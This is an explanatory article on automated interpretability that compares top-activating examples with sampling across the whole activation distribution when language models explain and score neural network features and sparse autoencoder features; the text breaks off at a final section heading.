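# Top-activating examples versus the whole activation distribution in explaining neural network features

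## What a feature explanation is and how it is made and scored

A feature explanation is a description, usually one sentence long, of the kind of text that makes one unit inside a neural network respond. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use these descriptions as labels. The labels help them find the units in a language model that respond to Arabic script, for example, or to spelling mistakes, and study what the model does with those units. A modern model has far too many units for people to label one by one, so since 2023 a second language model has done most of the labelling. It reads some texts to which a unit responded and describes what they have in common. Researchers then test the description on other texts. Both steps require choosing a few dozen texts from the many available, and researchers disagree about how to choose them.

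### Neurons, features and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that it recomputes at every layer. A neuron is one entry in the list at a given layer, and its activation on a token is the value of that entry for that token. Researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero.

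Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network with more things to represent than neurons uses a different combination of neurons for each thing, so each neuron helps represent several.

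A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this mixture. It is a small extra network, and researchers train it to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few active parts out of many thousands. If x is the list of activations at one token, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that direction is present, and b is a constant. The SAE computes the strengths from x by

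fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

where Wₑ and bₑ are numbers that it learns in training and ReLU turns every negative value into zero. Each direction is an SAE feature, and fᵢ(x) is its activation. Since researchers explain and score neurons and SAE directions in much the same way, the word "feature" can serve for both.

Many SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the example of one feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests typing errors. But an SAE can have a great many features. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4.

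An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, largely by design. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x), on the total activation. A feature therefore stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Gao and colleagues' SAE limits the number of active features directly, by keeping the k largest activations on each token and setting the others to zero. According to Kim and colleagues, fewer than 1% of features are typically active on a given input. The share can be much lower. One SAE in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) has about 131,000 features, of which 51 on average are active at once, so the average feature is active on roughly one token in 2,600.

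Some features also rarely activate because their subject matter is rare. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model, so a feature that tracks it activates on few tokens. The activation distribution of an SAE feature, meaning all the values it takes over a body of text, is therefore mostly zeros with a thin tail of positive values. An explanation has to describe the texts in that tail and exclude the rest.

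### From a body of text to a sentence

The current procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, built an open-source version for SAE features.

They first ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of a public training corpus, in pieces of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. Even with this much text, in the SAE with 131,000 features per layer, on average 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. Any rule for selecting examples may therefore have few to choose from when a feature is rare.

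Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, the language model that writes the explanation. They gave it 40 examples of 32 tokens each, and the feature fired somewhere in every one. Double angle brackets marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and a list after each example gave the activation strengths. One sample in the instructions reads "and he was over the moon to find", with brackets around "over the moon" and activations of 5, 6 and 9 on the three words. The explainer had to describe the common pattern briefly and did not need to mention uninformative examples. For the "over the moon" sample and two others like it, the instructions include a sample explanation that the feature responds to common idioms in text of positive sentiment.

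Suppose that a feature fires in 1,000 examples from the corpus and that the explainer has room for 40. There are three common ways to fill the places:

- Top-activating examples: sort the 1,000 by their highest activation and take the first 40.
- A random draw: take any 40 of the 1,000, each with the same chance.
- Stratified sampling: sort the 1,000 by strength into groups of equal number, called quantiles, and take a fixed number from each. With ten groups of 100, called deciles, that means four examples per decile.

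The random draw and the stratified one give similar samples. Deciles hold equal numbers of examples, so a random draw of 40 takes about four from each, and stratifying only makes that number exact. The top 40, by contrast, all come from the highest decile. If the feature fires on something different in the other nine, the explainer has no examples that show it.

Many researchers mix the methods. Bricken and colleagues gave 49 examples to their explainer, Claude 2. Ten came from the strongest band of activation and two from each of twelve weaker bands, with all bands equal in width but holding different numbers of examples. Five more were random text, and the last ten contained the feature's top-activating tokens in other contexts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simpler mix of up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations.

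### Four tasks for the scorer

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong, so a scorer tests it. The scorer is usually also a language model, sometimes the same one as the explainer in a new conversation. It receives the explanation and texts that the explainer did not have, without their activations, and predicts where the feature fires. The explanation scores higher when these predictions are more accurate. Researchers use several versions of this task, and one explanation from the instructions of Paulo and colleagues can illustrate them: "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

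Simulation is the oldest and most demanding way to score an explanation. In the OpenAI project, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 use the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of a text. Given a sentence about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski", a good simulator would predict high activations on "tight" and "end" and zero on every other token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

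Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability* that neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of text may give a poor picture of their activity. Bills and colleagues therefore tested simulations on two sets of excerpts, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes. One set had five random excerpts, and the other, called top-and-random, had five top-activating excerpts plus five random ones. The top-and-random set became the standard, mostly because simulation is expensive. A larger random sample would serve the same purpose with less bias, but it would cost more. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100 texts for each of 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs at least $3,600, and $18,700 if the model has to write out its prediction token by token.

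In detection, the scorer reads a few whole texts and answers yes or no on whether each activates the feature, without predicting numbers. For the football explanation, the sample answers are yes for the Gronkowski text, no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, and no for one about a "defensive end", which is another football position. The same 100,000 features cost $588 to score this way. The savings let a researcher test many more texts, including some on which the feature fires only weakly. Detection is also easier than simulation because the scorer can succeed without knowing which token in the text activates the feature.

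Fuzzing returns to individual tokens. The scorer sees each text with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on them. For example, marking "tight end" in the Gronkowski text is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a text about offensive line coaches is wrong. In a July 2024 report on an earlier stage of the same work, EleutherAI put the wrong marks in activating texts, on tokens where the feature does not fire, whereas the public feature library Neuronpedia describes a version that marks random tokens in non-activating texts.

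Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation was "verbs that link a subject to additional information", plus a remark that the tone is often formal or descriptive. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scorer that sees "is" in brackets can tell that the marked word fits. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because almost any English sentence contains such a verb and the explanation doesn't indicate which sentences activate the feature.

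Embedding scoring takes the least compute of the scoring tasks and needs no chat model. A small network of about 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each test text into vectors, and the similarity between the explanation's vector and a text's vector serves as the prediction. For example, the Gronkowski text should be closer to the football explanation than the text about months is. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text is closer to the explanation than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

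Simulation, detection, fuzzing and embedding concern the text that goes into the model. Paulo and colleagues also propose intervention scoring, in which a researcher changes the feature's activation and measures how well the explanation fits the text the model then produces.

### Counting right and wrong answers

In detection and fuzzing, every answer is yes or no, so the results fit in a two-by-two table.

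| | Scorer answers "activating" | Scorer answers "not activating" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Feature does not fire | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Four measures come out of this table.

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is TP / (TP + FN): the share of activating texts that the scorer recognises.
- Specificity is TN / (TN + FP): the share of non-activating texts that it recognises.
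- Precision is TP / (TP + FP): the share of its "activating" answers that are correct.
- Balanced accuracy is (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, which are common in test sets. EleutherAI's detection test had 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones per feature. A scorer that always answered "activating" would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Neuronpedia uses balanced accuracy for its fuzzing scores, with ten activating texts from each of ten quantiles and 100 non-activating texts.

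Precision and specificity both fall when the scorer marks too many non-activating texts as activating, but only precision also depends on how common the feature is. On a test of 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, a scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% gets 90 true positives and 5 false positives, for a precision of about 95%. On a million ordinary texts, of which one in a thousand activates the feature, the same scorer finds 900 of the 1,000 activating texts but also flags 49,950 others, and its precision drops below 2%. Paulo and colleagues report that most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so the second case is close to the real situation. High precision on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how the explanation would do on ordinary text.

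### Too broad and too narrow

While working on the project of Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao discovered a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". It became the standard example of how a bad explanation can score well. Gao and colleagues later reported that an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still scores highly. EleutherAI adapted the example to a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", to distinguish explanations that are too broad from those that are too narrow. "The word stop" is too broad because it also covers "the bus stop", while "the word stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop".

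In an invented example, 1,000 of a million texts contain the word "stop" once each. The word follows "don't" in 60 of these texts, "won't" in 40 and neither in 900. The feature fires in 100 of the million texts.

| Explanation | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | 100% | 10% | 99.9% |
| "The word stop after don't" | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The narrow explanation lowers sensitivity, while the broad one lowers precision but hardly changes specificity, because its 900 mistakes are a tiny share of almost a million non-activating texts. About nine times in ten, a test with 100 randomly chosen non-activating texts would include none containing "stop", and the broad explanation would get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method. Random non-activating texts are so varied that they can rarely show whether a feature responds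 to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. To expose the broad explanation, a test needs near-misses, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, such as "the bus stop".

Simulation scoring has the same problem. A simulator given only the explanation "the word stop" will predict a high activation at every "stop". That is correct nearly every time in the top-activating excerpts, and the random excerpts seldom contain the word, so the correlation stays high. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that a top-and-random set penalizes predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, so overly broad explanations tend to pass. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. They also note that measuring precision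 directly is extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator.

Researchers disagree about which activating texts the explainer should read. Some would give it only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, some would give it a sample from every level of activation, and others would have it describe strong and weak activations separately. They also disagree about which texts the scorer should judge, since a test without weak activations cannot penalize an explanation for missing them.

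## The case for explaining a feature by its strongest activations

In 2023, OpenAI set out to label every neuron in GPT-2 using GPT-4. According to Atkinson and Feucht, its researchers found that texts on which a neuron fired strongly led to better explanations than random texts did. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers then ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2. For each neuron, they found the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token and gave them to GPT-4 with the activation of every token. Atkinson and Feucht give the numbers as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. In both accounts, GPT-4 read less than 0.1% of the excerpts for each neuron.

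OpenAI had weaker examples available. The data OpenAI released with its code include random samples from several activation quantiles as well as the top-activating texts, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms.

### Why OpenAI scored on top-and-random sets

OpenAI added top-activating excerpts to its test because a small random sample contains few strong activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) adapted OpenAI's procedure to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their test had ten fragments, or 640 tokens, and they expected a random sample of that size to miss the strong activations of all but the most common features.

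According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI had a second reason. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, in which case a low score on random text is due to the neuron rather than the method. The researchers wanted to know whether the method would work if someone solved polysemanticity, and they used the top-and-random set to approximate that situation. Leo Gao's experiments on the same project give this some support. Gao searched for easily explained directions by alternately writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10 these directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random sets, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The search optimised the same kind of score, so some gain was bound to appear, but the gap is large.

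Most neurons scored poorly even on these favourable sets. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and found an average score of 0.160. OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about one in 300.

On random text alone, the scores were lower still. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same drop with SAE features and said it matched OpenAI's result. The drop may mean that an explanation written from the top examples doesn't apply to a feature's ordinary activations, or it may mean that the random sample is too small. When a few very large activations account for most of the variation, a sample that misses them underestimates the true correlation. Cunningham and colleagues stress this second possibility, though they accept that with enough text, random fragments would be the true test.

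The higher top-and-random score isn't a neutral baseline either. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, describes directions that stay active throughout texts full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" scores well because it separates those texts from random ones, even though it doesn't help predict which tokens within a text matter. In Chen's sample, a predictor given only each excerpt's average activation would have scored 0.288, well above GPT-4.

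### Strong activations as the cleanest signal

The best argument for top examples is statistical and doesn't depend on any of these scores. Superposition makes directions overlap, so a feature picks up some activity from unrelated things in the text. Cunningham and colleagues expect this interference to follow a roughly normal distribution, since it is the sum of many small contributions. Interference alone could therefore explain a weak activation, but almost certainly not a very strong one.

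An invented case shows how quickly the odds change. Suppose that a concept is present in 1 text in 1,000. The feature's activation a is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 5 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the concept is present are

odds = (1/999) × e^(5a − 12.5)

The first factor is the odds, before anyone looks at the activation, that the concept is present. The second is how many times more likely that activation is when the concept is present than when it is absent.

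| Activation | Times likelier if the concept is present | Chance that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,808 | 64% |
| 5 | about 268,000 | 99.6% |

An activation of 3 is almost always noise because texts without the concept outnumber texts with it by 999 to 1, even though 3 is closer to 5 than to 0.

If the explainer is given the 40 texts with the highest activations out of a million such texts, every one contains the concept, because their activations all lie above roughly 6.7, a level that interference almost never reaches. Stratified sampling, with four texts from each decile of the positive activations, would most likely give the explainer no real instances at all. About half a million texts have a positive activation, and nearly all of the 1,000 real instances fall in the top decile, where they make up 2% of the texts.

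That comparison is unfair to stratified sampling in one respect, because an SAE already removes much of the noise. According to the Alignment Forum post, the constant an SAE adds before the ReLU is almost always negative, so a feature stays at zero until the signal passes a threshold. If the threshold in the example were 4, about 870 texts would activate the feature, and 96% of them would contain the concept, including about three-quarters of the weakest decile. If the threshold were 3, more than half of the activating texts would lack the concept. The argument for using the strongest activations is therefore very strong for neurons and other directions without such a threshold, but much weaker for an SAE feature whose threshold is in the right place.

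The calculation also assumes that the concept is either present or absent, but many concepts come in degrees. A feature for anger might fire at 5 on a furious letter and at 3 on a mildly irritated one. Suppose 10,000 of the million texts contain a mild instance, with a mean activation of 3, in addition to the 1,000 that contain a strong one. The chance that a text with an activation of 3 contains the concept in some form then rises from about 1% to 48%. About 39 of the top 40 texts would still be strong instances, although mild instances are ten times as common. An explainer that read only those 40 could reasonably write "furious letters" and miss most of the texts the feature responds to.

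Cunningham and colleagues show a feature that may be of this kind. It fires mostly on apostrophes, especially at high activations, and the tokens with lower activations include other punctuation marks, which the researchers regard as conceptually similar. The strength of the activation can't show whether those commas and full stops are interference or weaker members of the category, and neither can a method that leaves out the weak examples.

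### Short explanations from few examples

Top examples also tend to give shorter and more definite explanations. An explainer that reads only apostrophes can write "apostrophes". If it also reads commas and full stops, it has to choose between a vaguer word, such as "punctuation", and a longer sentence with a qualification. For someone searching through thousands of features, "apostrophes" may well be the more useful label, even if it leaves out part of what the feature does. For some SAE features, top examples also gave the better explanation.

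Lee and colleagues found evidence that explainers do better with simpler input, at least when the explainer is weak. They kept OpenAI's examples and changed only the format. The original prompt listed every token with its activation, including zeros. Their simplest alternative showed the plain text, followed by a list of the tokens whose activations were in the top tenth. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.212. Five of the researchers rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their average rating was 4.3 out of 5 for the simpler format, compared with 3.5 for the original. Adding the activation values back to the simpler format made the results somewhat worse, and Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers struggle with too much complexity.

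The advantage disappeared with GPT-4, where the two prompts scored 0.175 and 0.174. The experiment didn't vary which texts the explainer read, so it applies to weak activations only by analogy. If the analogy holds, simplicity was a better reason to leave out weakly activating examples in 2023 than it is in 2026, when explainers are far more capable.

Limited context windows were another reason to use few examples. OpenAI's prompt took 2,338 tokens on average, and most of the models that Lee and colleagues used could read only about 4,096. Five top examples fitted, but five from each of ten deciles would not have. If the signal argument is right, five clean examples are also more useful than fifty doubtful ones. Current models can easily read the 40 short examples that Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, although the cost per feature still matters to anyone labelling millions of features.

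A small set of examples can also mislead even when all of them are strong. The Alignment Forum post describes a feature that GPT-4 explained as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data". In one of the feature's top-activating texts, the activation was 5.5 on a pound sign, 3.7 on a euro sign and 4.9 on a dollar sign. The explanation was too narrow even for the strongest activations, and the post suggests that including other currencies would have improved its score. Five texts with more dollar signs than pound signs could easily produce such a mistake. A larger sample of top examples might have corrected it without adding weak ones.

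### Top examples in current practice

Many researchers still work this way. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the protocol of Cunningham and colleagues. It takes the 20 fragments with the highest activations, gives five to GPT-4, and scores the explanation on a mix of top-activating and random fragments. *NeuronScope* (2026) handles polysemantic neurons by having one language model write broad explanations and another split them into separate meanings. But it defines a neuron's behaviour by the texts that produce large activations, so it misses any meaning that appears only at low activations.

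People who look up a feature may also see an explanation based on its strongest activations. Neuronpedia has a web page, or dashboard, for each feature, and one of its explainers uses the top-activating tokens with 24 tokens of text around each peak. According to its description, this explainer "forces concise explanations", such as "opinions, preferences, evaluations" for one feature and "Bro" for another. Chen found that Neuronpedia's stored examples for a GPT-2 SAE are 17 tokens long, and that in 91% of the activating examples the strongest activation falls on the middle token.

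Top-k explanation is the usual method for explaining features in vision models. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. For each image I and feature i, the method averages the feature's activation over all positions in the image to get a score S(i, I). It then shows the k highest-scoring images to a model that can read images, which describes what they have in common. The paper's experiments use k = 5.

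Their own alternative uses no examples. They feed a blank white image to the vision model, add the feature's direction to its internal state, and prompt the attached language model to describe the image. To compare methods, they generated images from each explanation and measured how often such an image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the Gemma 3 model, the blank-image method scored 0.675, while top-k with activation heatmaps on the images scored 0.791. The highest score, 0.838, came from a combination that still relies on top examples, adding the direction while the model processes the top five images.

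Ferrando and colleagues also found a weakness in top-k that has nothing to do with noise. A feature for branches may have top images that all happen to include a bird, and the explainer then writes "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The researchers examined the 300 features on which top-k and the blank-image method differed most by one of their measures. Top-k with heatmaps described a background feature as an animal in 125 of these. When they blacked out the parts of each image where the feature was inactive, this happened in only 23 cases for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. The top images did contain the concept, as the signal argument predicts, but they also contained something else, and five similar images gave the explainer little help in telling the two apart.

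He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, carry the preference for strong activations into the training of the explainer itself. Their explainer reads the feature's direction instead of example texts. It first learns from Neuronpedia's labels and then proposes several explanations for each new feature. Another language model writes texts to fit each explanation, and the target model processes the texts. The score of an explanation e is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

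s(e) = max over t of a(t)

where t runs over the texts and a(t) is the feature's activation on t. He and colleagues pair the highest-scoring explanation with a weaker one, train the explainer to prefer the first, and go through the whole process twice.

The trained explainer can be very specific. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's label referred to "coding syntax" and web development, and a text written from it produced an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's explanation named the programming language Dart and its standard library, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. He and colleagues also measured how well a language model could use explanations to write texts that activate the features. On one layer of the same model, SAEExplainer scored 46, against 21 for Neuronpedia's default labels and 39 for labels by GPT-5.

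These results are good evidence that pursuing strong activations can expose labels that are vague or plainly wrong. They are much less informative about coverage, because the training score depends only on the text with the highest activation for each explanation. Suppose four texts written from a narrow explanation produce activations of 9, 0, 0 and 0, while four from a broader one each produce 6. The narrow explanation wins 9 to 6, although three of its four texts didn't activate the feature. An explanation can also win while leaving out most of what activates the feature, since an unwritten text can't lower the maximum. For the "stop" feature, the explanation "the word stop after don't" would not score lower for omitting "won't stop".

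*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the highest-scoring of OpenAI's GPT-4 explanations, treating each as a claim that a neuron fires on all texts about a concept and on no others. Their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall was 0.50, so even the explanations that seemed best missed about half of the activating texts in the test.

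## The case for sampling the whole activation distribution

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that one neuron's top-activating sentences can suggest unrelated concepts in different datasets. The paper describes neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking an object, such as a business card, out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear explanation and missed the other two patterns.

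### One neuron, several concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, novels and two sets of Wikipedia text. Two annotators read each group of ten sentences and looked for a shared pattern. Each group held either the top-activating sentences for a neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction in BERT's internal space, or a random draw. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or randomly drawn.

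| Ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is an equal problem for relying on top examples. A random direction's top sentences shared a pattern as often as a neuron's did, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent one concept.

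Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its internal space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and alike. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 in 25. A few unusual sentences were in the top ten for many neurons, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora questions.

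The experiment varied the collection of text, not the strength of activation, so it is direct evidence for using varied text but only indirect evidence for using weaker examples. But a neuron's top-ten activations from two collections covered overlapping ranges only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. If those two collections were merged, the top ten would all come from one of them, and the other collection's pattern would appear only at lower activations.

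Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some consistent meaning across the full range of activations. They sorted sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted the words in each group. Among the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Within a single collection, word frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections, but that would almost never happen by chance. The researchers expect directions with consistent meaning to be hard to identify from top sentences, because a sentence usually involves several concepts at once.

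*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its use of top examples may avoid the illusion. The examples come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples includes text from at least two of them. The paper also focuses on neurons that predict one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of narrow text, but it doesn't cover weaker activations, which the paper leaves to future work.

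### Reading a feature at every level

Bricken and colleagues applied the lesson to SAE features. They thought their own earlier work had relied too much on top examples, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone reads their weaker activations. For example, when they searched the top 20 examples of each neuron in their small model for Arabic script, they found only one neuron with any, and only in a single example. But the neuron whose activity best matched their Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

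To study the Arabic feature itself, they scored each piece of text s by how much likelier it was in Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

They then compared this score with the feature's activation. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 98% at activations above 5, but only 25% where the feature was barely active.

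Bricken and colleagues call these figures the feature's specificity because they treat the feature as a detector of Arabic. A scorer does the reverse and uses the explanation "Arabic script" to predict where the feature activates, so the same figures measure the explanation's sensitivity. The explanation covers 98% of the strong activations and 25% of the weakest. An explainer given only top examples would write "Arabic script", and those examples would not show that three-quarters of the weakest activations were on something else.

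The feature also fails to fire on some Arabic. In the random examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature fired on each of them. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74.

Researchers studying a feature that responds to DNA sequences found a mistake in their own definition of DNA by looking at the feature's weak activations. Their automatic test accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but at lower levels the feature often fired on text that failed the test. When the researchers read examples from several levels, they found that in all but two of the disagreements the feature did indicate DNA, in a form the test excluded, such as "TGG AGT", which contains a space. The weak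 activations of their Hebrew feature, by contrast, included text in other scripts. Researchers therefore have to read a feature's weak activations to find out whether they are real instances of what it represents.

Bricken and colleagues had chosen these features because they were easy to define, so the team also rated a random selection of features. They divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled examples uniformly from the intervals. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored the examples without knowing whether they came from a neuron or an SAE feature. Jermyn formed one hypothesis for the whole range and then scored each interval out of 14. Up to five points were for how well the activating tokens fitted the hypothesis. The rest were for confidence, for how specific the hypothesis was, and for how well it fitted the words that the feature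 made the model more likely to produce.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis for the typical neuron. For SAE features, the stronger intervals fitted the hypothesis better than the weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature pointing in a slightly wrong direction could behave this way, in which case the weak activations are evidence of a flaw in the SAE that wouldn't be visible in the top examples. The study was small, with one rater and about 2.5 intervals per feature or neuron, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 12 and 0.

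They used a similar spread of examples when Claude was both explainer and scorer. The explainer saw 49 examples labeled with their activation intervals. The scorer then predicted activations for 60 other, unlabeled examples: six from the top interval, two from each of twelve weaker intervals, ten random, and twenty with top-activating tokens in other contexts. Of the 30 examples drawn from the feature's intervals, 24 came from below the top one, so an explanation that covered only the strongest activations would lose points. SAE features again scored higher than neurons.

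Bricken and colleagues also tried weighting every example by how common it is in real text, but this worked badly. Their features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to random text on which the feature did not fire. An explanation could score well by predicting zero nearly everywhere. A useful sample therefore has to contain far more activating text than real data does, and researchers still have to decide which activating text to include.

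### An explanation as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues answer that question by treating an explanation as a binary classifier, a rule that sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. They argue that a sparse feature is zero so often that predicting whether it fires captures most of the variation in its activation.

How much it captures depends on the nonzero values. Suppose that a feature fires on a share p of texts, and that its activation on those texts has mean m and standard deviation s. The variance over all texts is

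p(1 − p)m² + ps²

A classifier that predicts m when the feature fires and 0 otherwise accounts for the first term and misses the second. For a rare feature, 1 − p is close to 1, so the share of variance it explains is about

1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

Suppose a sparse feature's nonzero activations have mean m and standard deviation s. A classifier that predicts only whether the feature fires explains about 80% of the variance in the feature's activation if s is half of m, 50% if s equals m, and 20% if s is twice m. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't justify the classifier view. When a few very large activations dominate the variance, predicting them matters more than predicting whether the feature fires, so the variance argument favours top examples.

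A better reason for the classifier view is that people often want to know when a feature will fire. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a model for a specific feature among the possible uses of their method. Someone who sees an alert from such a monitor needs to know what kinds of text could have caused it. Unless the monitor ignores weak activations, that includes text that activates the feature weakly.

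If an explanation is a classifier, every activating text counts equally. Each decile holds a tenth of them by definition, so the explanation's overall sensitivity S is the plain average of its sensitivity in the ten deciles:

S = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10

An explanation that matches every text in the top decile of activations and half the texts in each of the other deciles has a sensitivity of 55%, but it would score 100% on a test drawn only from the top decile. A perfect score on that test guarantees an overall sensitivity of only 10%. Anything above that depends on how similar the texts with weaker activations are to those with the strongest.

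### Choosing examples by the quantity to be explained

Top examples are also a biased sample, because the researcher selects them by activation, which is what the explanation is meant to account for. A feature's activation may have several causes, and the highest activations tend to occur where all of them are present. The explainer's examples then contain a combination of causes that is rare among activating texts in general.

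In a hypothetical example, a feature has an activation of 3 on any text about trains. The activation rises by 1 if the text mentions a delay and by another 1 if the text is a complaint. Of 1,000 texts about trains, a fifth mention a delay and a fifth are complaints, independently of each other, so 40 are both and have an activation of 5. An explainer given only the top 40 will probably describe the feature as responding to complaints about late trains, although that description fits only 4% of the texts that activate it. A random sample of 40 would include about eight texts that mention a delay and about eight complaints, and the only thing all 40 would have in common is that they are about trains.

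This is compatible with the argument that strong activations are the cleanest, because the two rest on different assumptions about what else adds to an activation. In that argument, the interference comes from many small sources, which give the top texts nothing extra in common. Here, a single large source, such as the complaints, gives them a second shared property. The birds in the labels for a branch feature in a vision model may be an example of this, or they may only reflect a small sample.

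*Activation Pattern SVD*, a LessWrong post, points out that the most likely member of a distribution can look nothing like a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every real sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, a conclusion based on a few top-activating examples can be wrong about most examples.

Studying the whole activation range predates automated labelling. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article about neurons in a vision model that respond to curves, plots one neuron's activations over a whole dataset to show how often it fires and how often it fires strongly. The plot also includes negative values, which the network later sets to zero, to show how close the neuron came to firing on images where it didn't fire.

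### When a wide sample hides the pattern

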